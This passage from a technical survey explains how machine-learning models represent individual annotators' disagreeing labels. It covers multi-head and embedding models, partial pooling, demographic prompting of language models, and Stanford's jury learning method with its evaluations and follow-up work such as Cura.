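L = −Σ log *p*ⱼ(*y*ᵢⱼ | text *i*)

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the label annotator *j* gave to text *i*. A label from annotator 7 adjusts head 7 and the encoder but no other head. The model therefore learns to represent the text from everyone's labels, and only the final prediction step is specific to each annotator.

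The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. Davani and colleagues trained 18 separate models, one per annotator, which predicted the annotators' individual labels with an F1 score of 60.9. The shared encoder with 18 heads reached 63.2 and took 22 minutes to train per run instead of 158. A majority vote among the heads also matched the annotators' majority label slightly better than a conventional model trained on majority labels did, at 59.5 against 57.3. Even with a score of 63.2 on individual labels, the heads often predicted their own annotators' labels incorrectly.

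Heads work badly for annotators who labelled few examples. In a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and some had never marked a comment as showing a given emotion, so their heads could learn only to answer "no" for that emotion. With all 82 annotators, the multi-head model beat the conventional one on two of the six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29, it did so on four, although the ranges of scores overlapped a good deal in both comparisons.

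Davani and colleagues also suggest that developers could improve the model by using only the best-performing heads for the final prediction, which leaves some annotators out. In their discussion of ethics, however, they warn that weighting heads to match the majority label could exclude annotators who often disagree with it. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the warning if dissenters' heads tend to perform worse, as later evidence indicates they do.

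Davani's team doubted that thousands of heads would be computationally practical. Orlikowski and colleagues later trained 5,002 of them, so computing power is evidently not the obstacle. With two possible answers and 768 numbers per text, each head has 1,538 adjustable weights. Together the 5,002 heads have about 7.7 million, which is a small addition to an encoder with more than 100 million. The problem is too little data per annotator, since the average annotator in that experiment had supplied only 22 labels from which to set a head's 1,538 weights.

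### A shared network with a vector for each annotator

The other common design replaces the separate heads with one network that takes a description of the annotator as a second input. The description is a short list of numbers *e*ⱼ, called an embedding. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens, the prediction is

*p*(*y* | text *i*, annotator *j*) = softmax(φ(*h*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

where φ is a network that combines the text with the annotator and is the same for everybody. Training adjusts the encoder, φ and each annotator's numbers together.

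A toy version has two numbers per text and two per annotator. Suppose the story about the messages has a 1 for "breach of privacy" and a 1 for "reaction to suspected betrayal". One annotator's embedding is (2, −1), since she minds breaches of privacy a lot and makes some allowance for jealousy. Another annotator's is (0.5, −2). If φ multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, their scores for "wrong" are 1 and −1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.18. In a real model, training sets the numbers to whatever values reduce the loss. Nobody chooses what they stand for, and their meaning is often unclear.

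This design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items, which Xu and Jurgens consider its main advantage over separate heads. With an embedding of, say, 16 numbers, the model has to estimate 16 values from an annotator's 22 labels instead of 1,538. The network has already learned from everyone else how those values affect judgments, so a few labels may be enough to place a new annotator near people with similar views. Jury learning uses an embedding model partly for this reason. Davani's team proposed a compromise with one head for each cluster of annotators who tend to agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up the idea of clustering by agreement.

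Neither design can say much about a person who has labelled nothing, because that person has no trained head and no trained embedding.

### Borrowing labels from other people

When an annotator has given only a few labels, a model can ignore everyone else and trust those few, or it can ignore the individual and predict what the pool would say. Partial pooling is a weighted compromise between the two. In its simplest form, for an annotator with *n* labels,

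estimate = (*n* × own average + *k* × pool average) / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the strength of the prior, meaning the number of labels that the pool's average counts for.

Suppose an annotator has rated 20 stories on a scale from 0 ("not wrong at all") to 4 ("very wrong"). Her average is 3.0, while the pool's is 1.0. With a prior worth 20 labels, the estimate of her average is (20 × 3.0 + 20 × 1.0) / 40, or 2.0. With the same average over only five stories, the estimate would be 1.4, and over 200 it would be 2.8. If the system counts a rating of 2.5 or more as an objection, the estimate from 20 labels would wrongly imply that she doesn't object to the average story.

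Developers accept this because borrowing improves predictions on average. Suppose each person's ratings scatter around their true average with a variance of 1. Without borrowing, an estimate from 20 ratings has an expected squared error of 0.05. With borrowing, the error falls to about 0.01 for an ordinary annotator, whose true average is 1.0, but rises to about 1.01, twenty times what it was, for a dissenter whose true average is 3.0. If one annotator in a hundred is such a dissenter, the average error across the pool still drops by more than half. The model that borrows will therefore score better on a benchmark that reports only the average error, even though it nearly halves the dissenter's objection.

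Statisticians often estimate the strength of the prior from the data by dividing the variance within one person's ratings by the variance between people's true averages. If 10% of the pool are dissenters at 3.0 and all the others share one lower average, the prior counts as about two labels and our annotator's estimate is 2.8, still close to 3.0. If only 1% are dissenters, the prior counts as about 25 labels and her estimate falls to 1.9. The rarer a view is, the more the method pulls its holders' estimates towards everyone else's, so it weakens the same views that a majority vote already erases.

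Neural annotator models rarely contain this formula, but they behave somewhat like it. The shared parts learn mostly from the majority's labels, and common training settings keep each annotator's individual parameters small until there is enough evidence to change them. Xu and Jurgens classify most existing annotator models as partially pooled and consider this the most successful approach. They also warn that models that shift their estimate of a person towards a demographic group's average can understate the differences within that group.

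### Thirteen thousand judges on Reddit

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, applied annotator models to moral judgment. They used the same Reddit forum of personal conflicts as Lourie and colleagues, but kept track of who gave each verdict. After removing people with five verdicts or fewer, they had 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 members, about 16 each. Members sided with the poster in 71% of these verdicts.

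The models used the title of a post to predict what a given member would say. The researchers compared several ways of representing the member. The simplest was an ID number. Another averaged the embeddings of comments the member had written about other conflicts, and a third linked members who had commented on the same posts.

When verdicts were divided at random between training and testing, the best model was right 86% of the time, but it had usually seen other people's verdicts on the same conflict. When the test contained only new conflicts, accuracy fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, depending on the method. Always answering "not in the wrong" would have scored 71%. The models' macro-F1 scores were 53 to 56, only slightly above that baseline's 50.

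One test used conflicts that appeared in the training data and judges who did not. The ID number therefore carried no information, but the version that relied on it was still right 84.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% when the training data included the judges. The two test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but identifying the judge seems to have added about one percentage point. The models reached 86% mostly by learning what the forum thought of each conflict.

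Some of the weakness may come from using only the title of each post instead of the full post. A title leaves out most of what makes a quarrel hard to judge, although the researchers report that the full post raised accuracy only slightly and lowered F1. They also found higher F1 scores for conflicts within families (65 to 68) than for conflicts between strangers or colleagues (59 to 62), and concluded that personalisation helps more when the people involved are close. But for new conflicts they report no results for a model without information about the judge, so family quarrels may be easier to predict with or without personalisation.

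Accuracy varied a lot between judges and rose slightly with the number of verdicts a judge had contributed (a correlation of about 0.2).

Plepi and colleagues point out that someone could use such a model to profile a person's views and discriminate against them. The forum's members volunteered opinions about strangers' quarrels, which is not the same as agreeing to have their future judgments predicted.

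### What a demographic profile adds

When a model has few labels from a person, using their age, gender, race or education to predict the rest risks the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research which found that white annotators are, on average, more likely to label African-American English as toxic. That doesn't mean every white annotator is. Similarly, if 60% of women and 50% of men call some act wrong, predicting that each woman will say "wrong" is mistaken for 40% of women.

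The 2023 experiment tested whether profiles improve a multi-head model. The researchers inserted a layer for each group, such as one shared by all the women, between the encoder and the individual heads. They compared this model with the plain one and with a control in which they assigned annotators to groups at random. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. They found no significant difference for any group defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

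The plain model already had at least some labels from each annotator, and those labels may have contained whatever the profile could add. A profile could still help the model predict the labels of someone whose labels it has never seen. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this as well. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. They trained Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text plus four of the annotator's demographic attributes, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

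For annotators who also appeared in the training data, the attributes helped somewhat and the ID number helped much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no real difference. For new annotators, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

These results are consistent once the gain is broken down by annotator. Nearly all of the improvement from adding the attributes came from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. Predictions for annotators with common profiles did not consistently improve, so the model had learned to recognise individuals but hardly anything about groups.

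However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic information improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Group differences also seem to be largest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as with gay annotators and homophobic comments, and general collections of emails and tweets contain few such texts. Demographic profiles might well improve predictions more on a dataset made up of attacks on particular groups. For ordinary text, though, a developer will learn far more about what somebody thinks from their past labels than from a demographic form.

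### Who the models get wrong

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far of whether these models predict dissenters as well as they predict everyone else. They assembled 46 English datasets, including Leonardelli and colleagues' dataset of offensive tweets and a set of judgments about social norms. They tested 15 algorithms on these datasets, including multi-head models, models with annotator embeddings, and simple averages as baselines.

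They gave every annotator a disagreement score. For each text, this is the share of the other annotators who chose a different label, and the score is the average over all the texts the person labelled. If five people split three to two, each of the two dissenters disagrees with three of the other four and gets 0.75 for that text. Each member of the majority gets 0.5. The researchers also measured sparsity, the share of texts a person had not labelled. They then fitted this equation:

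error = α + β₁ × disagreement + β₂ × sparsity + γ × number of test labels

The constant α differs for each dataset and algorithm pair, so the equation describes differences only between people in the same dataset under the same algorithm. Disagreement and sparsity are in standard deviations, and the error is the squared prediction error divided by the square of the scale's range.

The error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes-or-no labels and predictions, that means two or three extra mistakes per hundred labels. A model would make about ten more mistakes per hundred for an annotator two standard deviations above the average than for one two standard deviations below. On a five-point scale, a typical error of one point would grow to about 1.2 points if disagreement rose by one standard deviation. The effect is modest, but it persisted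 when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they varied the mix of datasets.

An algorithm that predicts the average of other people's labels will always show some effect of this kind, because it does worst on people who differ from the average. Annotator models are meant to overcome this. If they had fully succeeded with people who consistently dissent, their error on each person would depend on how predictable that person is rather than on how many others agree with them.

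Sparsity made no significant difference (coefficient 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). Lowmanstone and colleagues had expected the model to predict people with fewer labels less accurately, as the poorly trained heads in the Davani team's model and the small correlation on Reddit would suggest. Partial pooling may explain the result. A model that borrows heavily from other annotators' labels can predict ordinary annotators well from few labels of their own, and needs many only for unusual annotators. The equation has no interaction term between disagreement and sparsity, so it can't show whether extra labels help dissenters in particular. That would be worth knowing, because paying dissenters to label more is one of the few remedies a developer can easily apply.

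### Careless clicks or minority views

Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions will disagree with about half of the other annotators' labels. Someone who reads every text closely but judges by unusual principles might disagree just as often, and so get the same disagreement score. No model can predict the random clicks, and no one's view is lost if it fails, but failing to predict the careful dissenter's labels defeats the purpose of the method.

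Lowmanstone and colleagues can't separate the two, because they relied on each dataset's creators to remove bad labels, and some creators are stricter than others. Nobody has worked out how much of the 0.025 belongs to each group. Annotators who change their minds also limit how accurate any model can be. If a person gives the same yes-or-no answer on a second reading 74% of the time, as with the offensive tweets, and the two answers are independent draws with the same odds, then even a perfect model of that person is wrong about 15% of the time. Annotators who are less consistent than this will have higher disagreement scores and higher errors, whatever their values.

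Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In the 2025 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues found that using annotators' ID numbers brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one mainly on texts that divided the annotators. If the disagreement had been pure noise, the model could have learned little from an ID, so part of it must have been stable. Pooling should also lead to larger prediction errors for sincere people with rare views, even if they never make a mistake.

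A stable pattern in someone's labels doesn't have to reflect their moral views, however. A model can gain accuracy by learning that annotator 72 never uses the top of the scale, which may be a habit of filling in forms rather than a conviction. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask annotators to label a few dozen items twice and then compare people who are equally consistent. If errors still rose with disagreement, carelessness could not explain the pattern.

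### Language models that imitate annotators

A developer can also ask a general language model, with no special architecture, to predict how a particular person would answer. The prompt may contain the person's own earlier labels or just a demographic description.

Predicting an annotator's labels from their earlier ones works reasonably well. The winners of the LeWiDi competition used this method, and so did the runner-up at predicting individual annotators. The winning team found that adding demographic information made a negligible difference. The irony dataset, with 506 annotators, was still difficult. Leonardelli and colleagues report that only the winner did significantly better there than a baseline that always gave the most frequent label, and the improvement was modest, with 28.9% of its predictions wrong compared with 31.6% for the baseline. The competition did not test the method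 on new annotators. Lowmanstone's team tried language models in preliminary tests but dropped them because they were expensive and no more accurate than the other algorithms.

Demographic descriptions take less work, since they require no labels from anyone. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested them on 23 open models, which rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings given by real annotators from a demographic group. They did this once with no description in the prompt and once with a line telling the model to answer as, for example, a Black woman.

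Without a description of the annotator, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a description moved base models, which have only learned to continue text, closer to every group. It moved models with further training as assistants closer to white annotators and men, but further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness. On that task, telling an assistant model to answer as a Black annotator moved it further from Black annotators' real answers. The change was equivalent to moving about 30% of its predicted answers one step in the wrong direction.

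The assistant models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. Black annotators rated the comments 0.05 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the description "Black" raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women rated them almost exactly at the average, but the description "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt activates a stereotype of who takes offence. They summarise their results as a benefit for majority groups and a harm to minorities. This is only partly right, because descriptions also improved predictions for annotators without a college education and worsened them for those with graduate degrees.

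Descriptions can also erase the differences within a group. One Reddit comment in the data told old, religious politicians, in crude terms, to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". Four ratings of one comment are weak evidence, but the assistant models generally concentrated their probability on one or two of the five answers. Orlikowski and colleagues had already linked the weak results of demographic prompts to earlier findings that chatbots simplify the range of opinion within a group. They suggest that learning from individuals' own labels could avoid this.

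Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but the descriptions helped them no more than they helped smaller models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so today's strongest systems might do better. But a description like "Black woman, college degree" would still fit many people who disagree with one another. If a developer fills ten seats on a panel with that description and takes the model's most probable answer each time, all ten votes will be identical. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using such prompts instead of recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

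## Jury learning: how it works and what its tests found

Jury learning fills the seats on such a panel with predictions about real annotators instead of demographic descriptions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. The deployer must specify who sits on the jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. A model predicts how individual annotators who fit those seats would rate a new comment, and the average of the predicted ratings is the verdict. Stanford HAI, the research institute behind the work, describes the annotators of an ordinary classifier as an implicit jury on which the majority rules.

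### Predicting one juror

Each prediction starts from embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent the comment, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, such as women, parents or liberals. The comment's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model for English tweets that the researchers first fine-tuned on a large set of toxicity labels. Each annotator has a personal embedding of 32 numbers, and each group has one of the same size that all its members share. The group embeddings help when a person has labelled few comments, while the personal embedding captures how that person differs from their groups.

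The rest of the design comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film. A film service can usually draw on other people's ratings of the same film. A moderation classifier mostly meets comments that nobody has rated, so jury learning has to work from the text. The model joins the embeddings into one long list *x*₀ and passes it through a Deep & Cross Network, whose cross layers compute

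*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and training adjusts the weights *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ. The multiplication lets one piece of information change the effect of another. A joke about prayer might raise the predicted rating a lot for a religious annotator and hardly at all for anyone else. Further layers of an ordinary neural network pick up patterns that these products miss. The output is a single number, the annotator's predicted rating on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

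Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Gordon and colleagues trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because such models soon begin to memorise their training examples, and trained the other parts for eight more passes.

### From twelve predictions to a verdict

A deployer can describe a seat with one characteristic ("Black"), with several ("Black LGBTQ+ woman"), or by picking a particular annotator. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and takes the average. Another draw might have put different people in the same seats, so the system repeats the procedure 100 times. If *s*ⱼ is the predicted rating of juror *j*, jury *t* has the score

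*v*ₜ = (1/12) Σ *s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over its twelve jurors, and the final score is the median of *v*₁ to *v*₁₀₀. Statisticians call this a median of means. The comment counts as toxic if the median reaches a cut-off, which the researchers put at 1, the rating for "slightly toxic". When the labels are yes or no instead of ratings, each jury takes a majority vote.

If the average predicted rating for a jury composition is 1.1 and individual jurors' predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of twelve jurors has a standard deviation of 0.23. About a third of juries will then score below 1 and pass the comment. The median of 100 juries has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it will almost always be above 1. The interface also shows how the 100 juries split, so the deployer would see that about a third of them disagreed with the verdict.

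Drawing more juries doesn't bring in more opinions, because all the jurors come from the same pool. After enough draws, the final score usually settles near the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's number of seats. Gordon and colleagues point out that the median protects the verdict from a few badly predicted jurors but protects it much less when the model is wrong about most of them. The interface rejects a jury composition if the dataset has too few people to fill its seats.

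### Seats that change with the topic

In a conditional jury, the comment determines who fills some of the seats, much as academic conferences choose different reviewers for each paper. Gordon and colleagues' sample program keeps six jurors the same for every tweet. It gives the other six seats to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". They also describe an imaginary news site whose members reserve four of the twelve seats for the group that an article's category concerns, such as women for articles on women's rights.

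The rule that assigns these seats is a small classifier and can make mistakes. A tweet that mocks the #MeToo movement without using the hashtag gets no extra women. The sample program looks for "#blm" only if it hasn't found "#metoo", so a tweet with both tags, perhaps about the abuse of a Black woman, gets six women of any race. The program is only an illustration, and a deployer could write a more careful rule or use a statistical model to sort comments by topic. But Gordon and colleagues tested only juries with fixed compositions, so their results don't show whether conditional seats produce better verdicts.

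### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

A counterfactual jury is the composition closest to the current one that would give the opposite verdict. Suppose group A's mean predicted score for a comment is 0.6, group B's is 1.8, and a score above 1 means toxic. If *b* of the twelve seats go to group B, the jury's expected score is

*v* = (0.6 × (12 − *b*) + 1.8 × *b*) / 12 = 0.6 + 0.1*b*

The original jury of nine A seats and three B seats gives 0.9, so the comment stays up. Replacing one A seat with a B seat gives exactly 1.0, which doesn't change the verdict because removal requires a result above 1. Replacing a second gives 1.1 and reverses the verdict, so the counterfactual jury has seven A seats and five B seats.

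The result for four seats depends on the threshold for a toxic verdict, which Gordon and colleagues apply inconsistently. Their definition of a counterfactual jury requires a score above 1, but their moderator study also counts a score of exactly 1 as toxic. Under that looser rule, one swap would be enough to remove the comment.

With more groups, a computer has to search for the answer. If *p*ₖ is the number of seats that group *k* has now, the search looks for new whole numbers *p*ₖ* that minimise

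Σ (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ*)²

while still adding up to twelve and putting the score on the other side of the cut-off. In the example the minimum is (9 − 7)² + (3 − 5)², or 8. Because of the squares, the search prefers to take seats from several groups. If the nine A seats had belonged to two groups with the same mean score, with five and four seats, taking one seat from each would cost 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Taking both from one group would cost 8, although either change replaces two jurors.

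A moderator can use the result to see how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition. If swapping one juror would reverse the verdict, the comment may warrant human review. If every group's mean is below 1, no mix of groups can produce a toxic verdict, although a jury of hand-picked individuals still might.

### How accurate the predictions are

The tests used a dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). It has 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, which 17,280 American crowd workers rated for toxicity. Each comment received five ratings, and most workers rated 20 comments for one dollar. Kumar and colleagues over-sampled comments whose scores from an existing classifier fell in the range where pilot raters had disagreed most. All five raters gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments.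 When Gordon and colleagues reduced the ratings to a yes or no at "slightly toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

The researchers kept 5,000 comments out of training and measured how far, on average, the predicted ratings were from the ones people had given. The standard classifier in this comparison uses the same language model but makes one prediction per comment for everybody.

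| Annotators in the test | Error of the standard classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that always guessing the average rating gives an error of about 1.05 on this dataset. The standard classifier is therefore only slightly better than a constant guess at predicting individuals, and for Black annotators it seems to be no better. Jury learning almost closes the gap between groups, reducing the difference in error between Black and Asian annotators from 0.29 to 0.03. But these are group averages, so they don't show how well the model predicts a Black annotator who disagrees with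 most other Black annotators.

A version of the model that was given each annotator's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81. Group membership accounts for 0.09 of the 0.29 improvement, and information about the individual for the other 0.20. Orlikowski and colleagues reached a similar result with other datasets. The predictions are accurate mainly because the model was trained on each juror's earlier ratings, although deployers choose jurors mainly by group.

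Some of the improvement from modelling individual annotators may come from learning which ones are strict. Kumar and colleagues improved an existing classifier's accuracy by 86% on average by giving each annotator a personal cut-off, compared with 22% for a cut-off per demographic group. Gordon and colleagues cite this work but don't compare jury learning with a standard classifier that uses personal cut-offs, so their results don't show how much the model has learned about what particular people object to.

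Xu and colleagues also re-tested jury learning on five datasets, with a different language model for the text. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the model had to predict ratings from many people who were not in its training data. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment, their own model and the other leading methods performed about equally well on this dataset. The re-test is a fair warning against applying jury learning to new people, but it is weaker evidence about deployed juries, whose members all come from the training data.

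### How accurate the verdicts are

A verdict combines many predictions, so the error of the average matters more than the error for each juror. The dataset has no comments with twelve raters, so Gordon and colleagues used comments with ten and treated each comment's raters as a jury. They compared the jury's actual average rating with the model's predicted average for the same people. Across 550 such juries, the error was 0.27. The standard classifier's error was 0.41, even though the raters were an ordinary sample of the pool, not chosen to represent a minority. With only ten raters, the average depends a good deal on who they are, and jury learning uses that information.

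If the model's errors for the ten jurors were independent, averaging would reduce a typical error of 0.61 to about 0.19 (0.61 divided by the square root of 10). The measured error was 0.27, which suggests that the errors are partly correlated, as they would be if the model misread a comment and got every juror's rating wrong. Adding jurors wouldn't remove this shared error.

A typical error of 0.27 is large compared with the effect of changing a few seats. In the example with groups A and B, two swaps moved the score by only 0.2, from 0.9 to 1.1, and both scores were within 0.1 of the cut-off. Comparing two jury compositions may be more reliable than relying on either score alone, because an error that affects all jurors equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But the verdict depends on whether the score is above or below 1, so for a comment this close to the cut-off,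 the model could easily give a different verdict from the real jurors.

Gordon and colleagues also never assembled a real jury with the composition a deployer had chosen and compared its average with the predicted one. The ten-person test comes closest, but it used whichever annotators had rated the comment.

### What the moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to find out what juries people would set up. Seventeen worked on Discord and five on Reddit, with some overlap, and all were aged 18 to 34. Each received $40 for a survey about "YourPlatform", an imaginary social network that was considering a jury algorithm. The moderators read sample comments and then filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

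The average comment in the dataset had raters who were 74% White. The proportion of non-White jurors on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that of non-White raters in the dataset, or about nine of the twelve seats. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

The juries also contained 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's usual mix. The ratio is so large because only about 1% of Kumar and colleagues' raters were non-binary, and it amounts to just under four of the twelve seats. The survey form may have contributed, since it offered four options for gender, and a moderator who spread the seats evenly over them would have given three to non-binary jurors without intending to favour them. Any jury built from this dataset would also have to fill those seats from the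 same 170 or so people. Before computing verdicts, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seat descriptions because moderators had asked for more people with some combination of identities than the data contained.

The form left out two of the characteristics that best predict how people rate comments. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, people who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, compared with people who considered it unimportant. LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of other raters. Raters from racial minorities had only 1.13 times the odds of other raters, and Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between men, women and non-binary people or between conservatives and liberals. Race and gender probably matter more when a comment attacks a particular race or gender. For ordinary comments,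 a deployer would probably change more verdicts by selecting jurors by religion than by race or gender.

### What the changed decisions mean

After the survey, Gordon and colleagues ran the moderators' jury compositions through the model and compared the verdicts with those of the standard classifier. On average, 13.6% of the decisions changed, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. Two randomly chosen original raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time on the rest, equivalent to vote splits of about 63 to 37 and 75 to 25.

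The researchers attribute the changes to the greater diversity of the juries, but the comparison changed both the jurors and the model. For ten-person juries with the dataset's usual mix of raters, jury learning gave different and more accurate scores than the standard classifier, so it would have changed some decisions even if the moderators had chosen that mix. Running the new model once with the usual mix and once with the moderators' juries would separate the two effects. Without that test, the 13.6% reflects both the new model and the moderators' choices, and the share due to the choices is unknown.

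The difference in disagreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. When a comment divides its raters, its average score tends to lie near the cut-off, where a small change in the prediction can reverse the verdict, so even random errors would change more decisions on divisive comments than on others. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), Gordon estimated that collecting such a dataset again from other randomly chosen annotators would reverse roughly 40% of the labels. Predictions averaged over many jurors should be more stable than five people's votes, but they probably still have some of this instability.

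The changed verdicts are probably closer to what jurors who fitted the moderators' compositions would have said. When the researchers sampled such jurors individually, the model's average error for them was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. This doesn't show that the changed verdicts are better, because these comments have no correct answer to score the two systems against, and the moderators never reviewed the verdicts their own juries produced. Getting closer to the jurors' views is an improvement only if those jurors are the right people to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) accordingly interprets jury learning as treating annotators as authorities on the answer, not as evidence for it.

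### Courtroom juries and panels of AI judges

Gordon and colleagues borrow only two features from the American legal jury: a group votes in place of a single judge, and its members are selected by some procedure. Legal jurors hear evidence, deliberate and sometimes change their minds, but the jurors in this system don't interact, because each is a separate prediction about one comment. In court, the parties also argue over who may sit on the jury, whereas a deployer can set the jury's composition alone.

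*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the metaphor for another reason. It criticises the term "jury pluralism", which some AI researchers use for methods that combine several people's preferences. Jurors in court are supposed to decide what the law permits them to conclude about the case, regardless of their personal preferences. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between asking annotators for their view and asking them to apply a rule. Kumar and colleagues' raters gave their own view of what is toxic, so a jury built from their ratings is more like a small opinion poll than a trial.

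Developers also call panels of language models "juries", and they choose these models for accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, built to check AI-written summaries and answers, in *Who Judges the Judge?*. It has ten models available as judges. For each text, a separate program estimates how likely each judge is to come close to a human expert's score. The judges with the highest estimates form the jury, and the system weights their scores in proportion to their estimated reliability. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) similarly combines nine small language models by estimated reliability and marks them against a single correct answer. On a contested comment, this kind of selection would favour judges that agree with whoever supplied the reference score. A deployer using jury learning can instead choose jurors because they disagree with the usual label.

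The theory behind accuracy panels is Condorcet's jury theorem. If every member is independently right more than half the time, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right. Fujie (2026) points out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that visible disagreement also grows with the panel. Seven advisers who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority in 87% of cases, but at least one of them dissents in 92%.

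For large panels, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy of one adviser, and multiplies the chance of unanimity by about *p*. The two factors are equal when *p* is 0.8, the crossover Fujie reports. Below 0.8, the chance of some dissent approaches certainty faster than the chance of a correct majority does. A panel can therefore work well and still be divided, but any split means that at least one adviser is wrong. On a contested item there may be no correct answer, in which case *p* has no meaning and the theorem gives no reason to trust a larger jury more.

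Some newer systems use language models as jurors with invented identities. In *CyberJurors* (2026), they decide whether the buyer or the seller should win a dispute on a second-hand shopping site. The prompt gives each juror a name, age, gender, occupation, personality and interests, and tells it to let its background and "cognitive biases" shape the verdict. But these jurors aren't based on any real person's past judgments, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that such prompts moved some models' answers further from those of the group named in the prompt.

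### What has come of it since 2022

The Stanford Daily reported in October 2022 that the researchers hoped to deploy jury learning soon on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. There seems to be no public record of either company adopting it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, Gordon (2023) presents the method as one part of a broader approach and names poster design and medical treatment as other tasks on which people disagree about the right answer.

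The most direct successor to jury learning is Cura, a prototype that selects posts for online communities (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023). An administrator chooses some members as curators and sets a threshold, such as half. A post appears in the main feed if enough curators have voted for it or a model predicts that they would. Until then it stays in a less visible area. As other members vote, the model updates its predictions, giving most weight to people whose past votes resemble a curator's.

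He and colleagues trained and tested the model on almost two million votes from Reddit users who had made their voting history public. It predicted individual votes with 81.96% accuracy, compared with 65.96% for a model that predicts the majority's vote on each post. Some of that accuracy came from other people's votes on the same posts, as with the moral verdicts that Plepi and colleagues studied. In a test with new posts, accuracy started at 73% and reached 82% after ten other members had voted. The training procedure gives extra weight to votes against the majority on a post, and accuracy on those votes remained above 70%. Other developers could use the same weighting to stop a model from pulling its predictions of dissenters' votes towards everyone else's.

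Changing the curators had a visible effect. For the same political posts, the predicted approval rates of curators from a conservative forum and a liberal one had a correlation of −0.34. Twenty crowd workers compared pairs of feeds and correctly identified which one a particular group had curated in 84.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The tests used past votes and ran outside Reddit's own systems, so they don't show how a community would react to having curators.

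*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) applies the jury idea to chatbots. A separate model for each juror scores a possible response, and a formula combines the scores *j*₁ to *j*ₙ:

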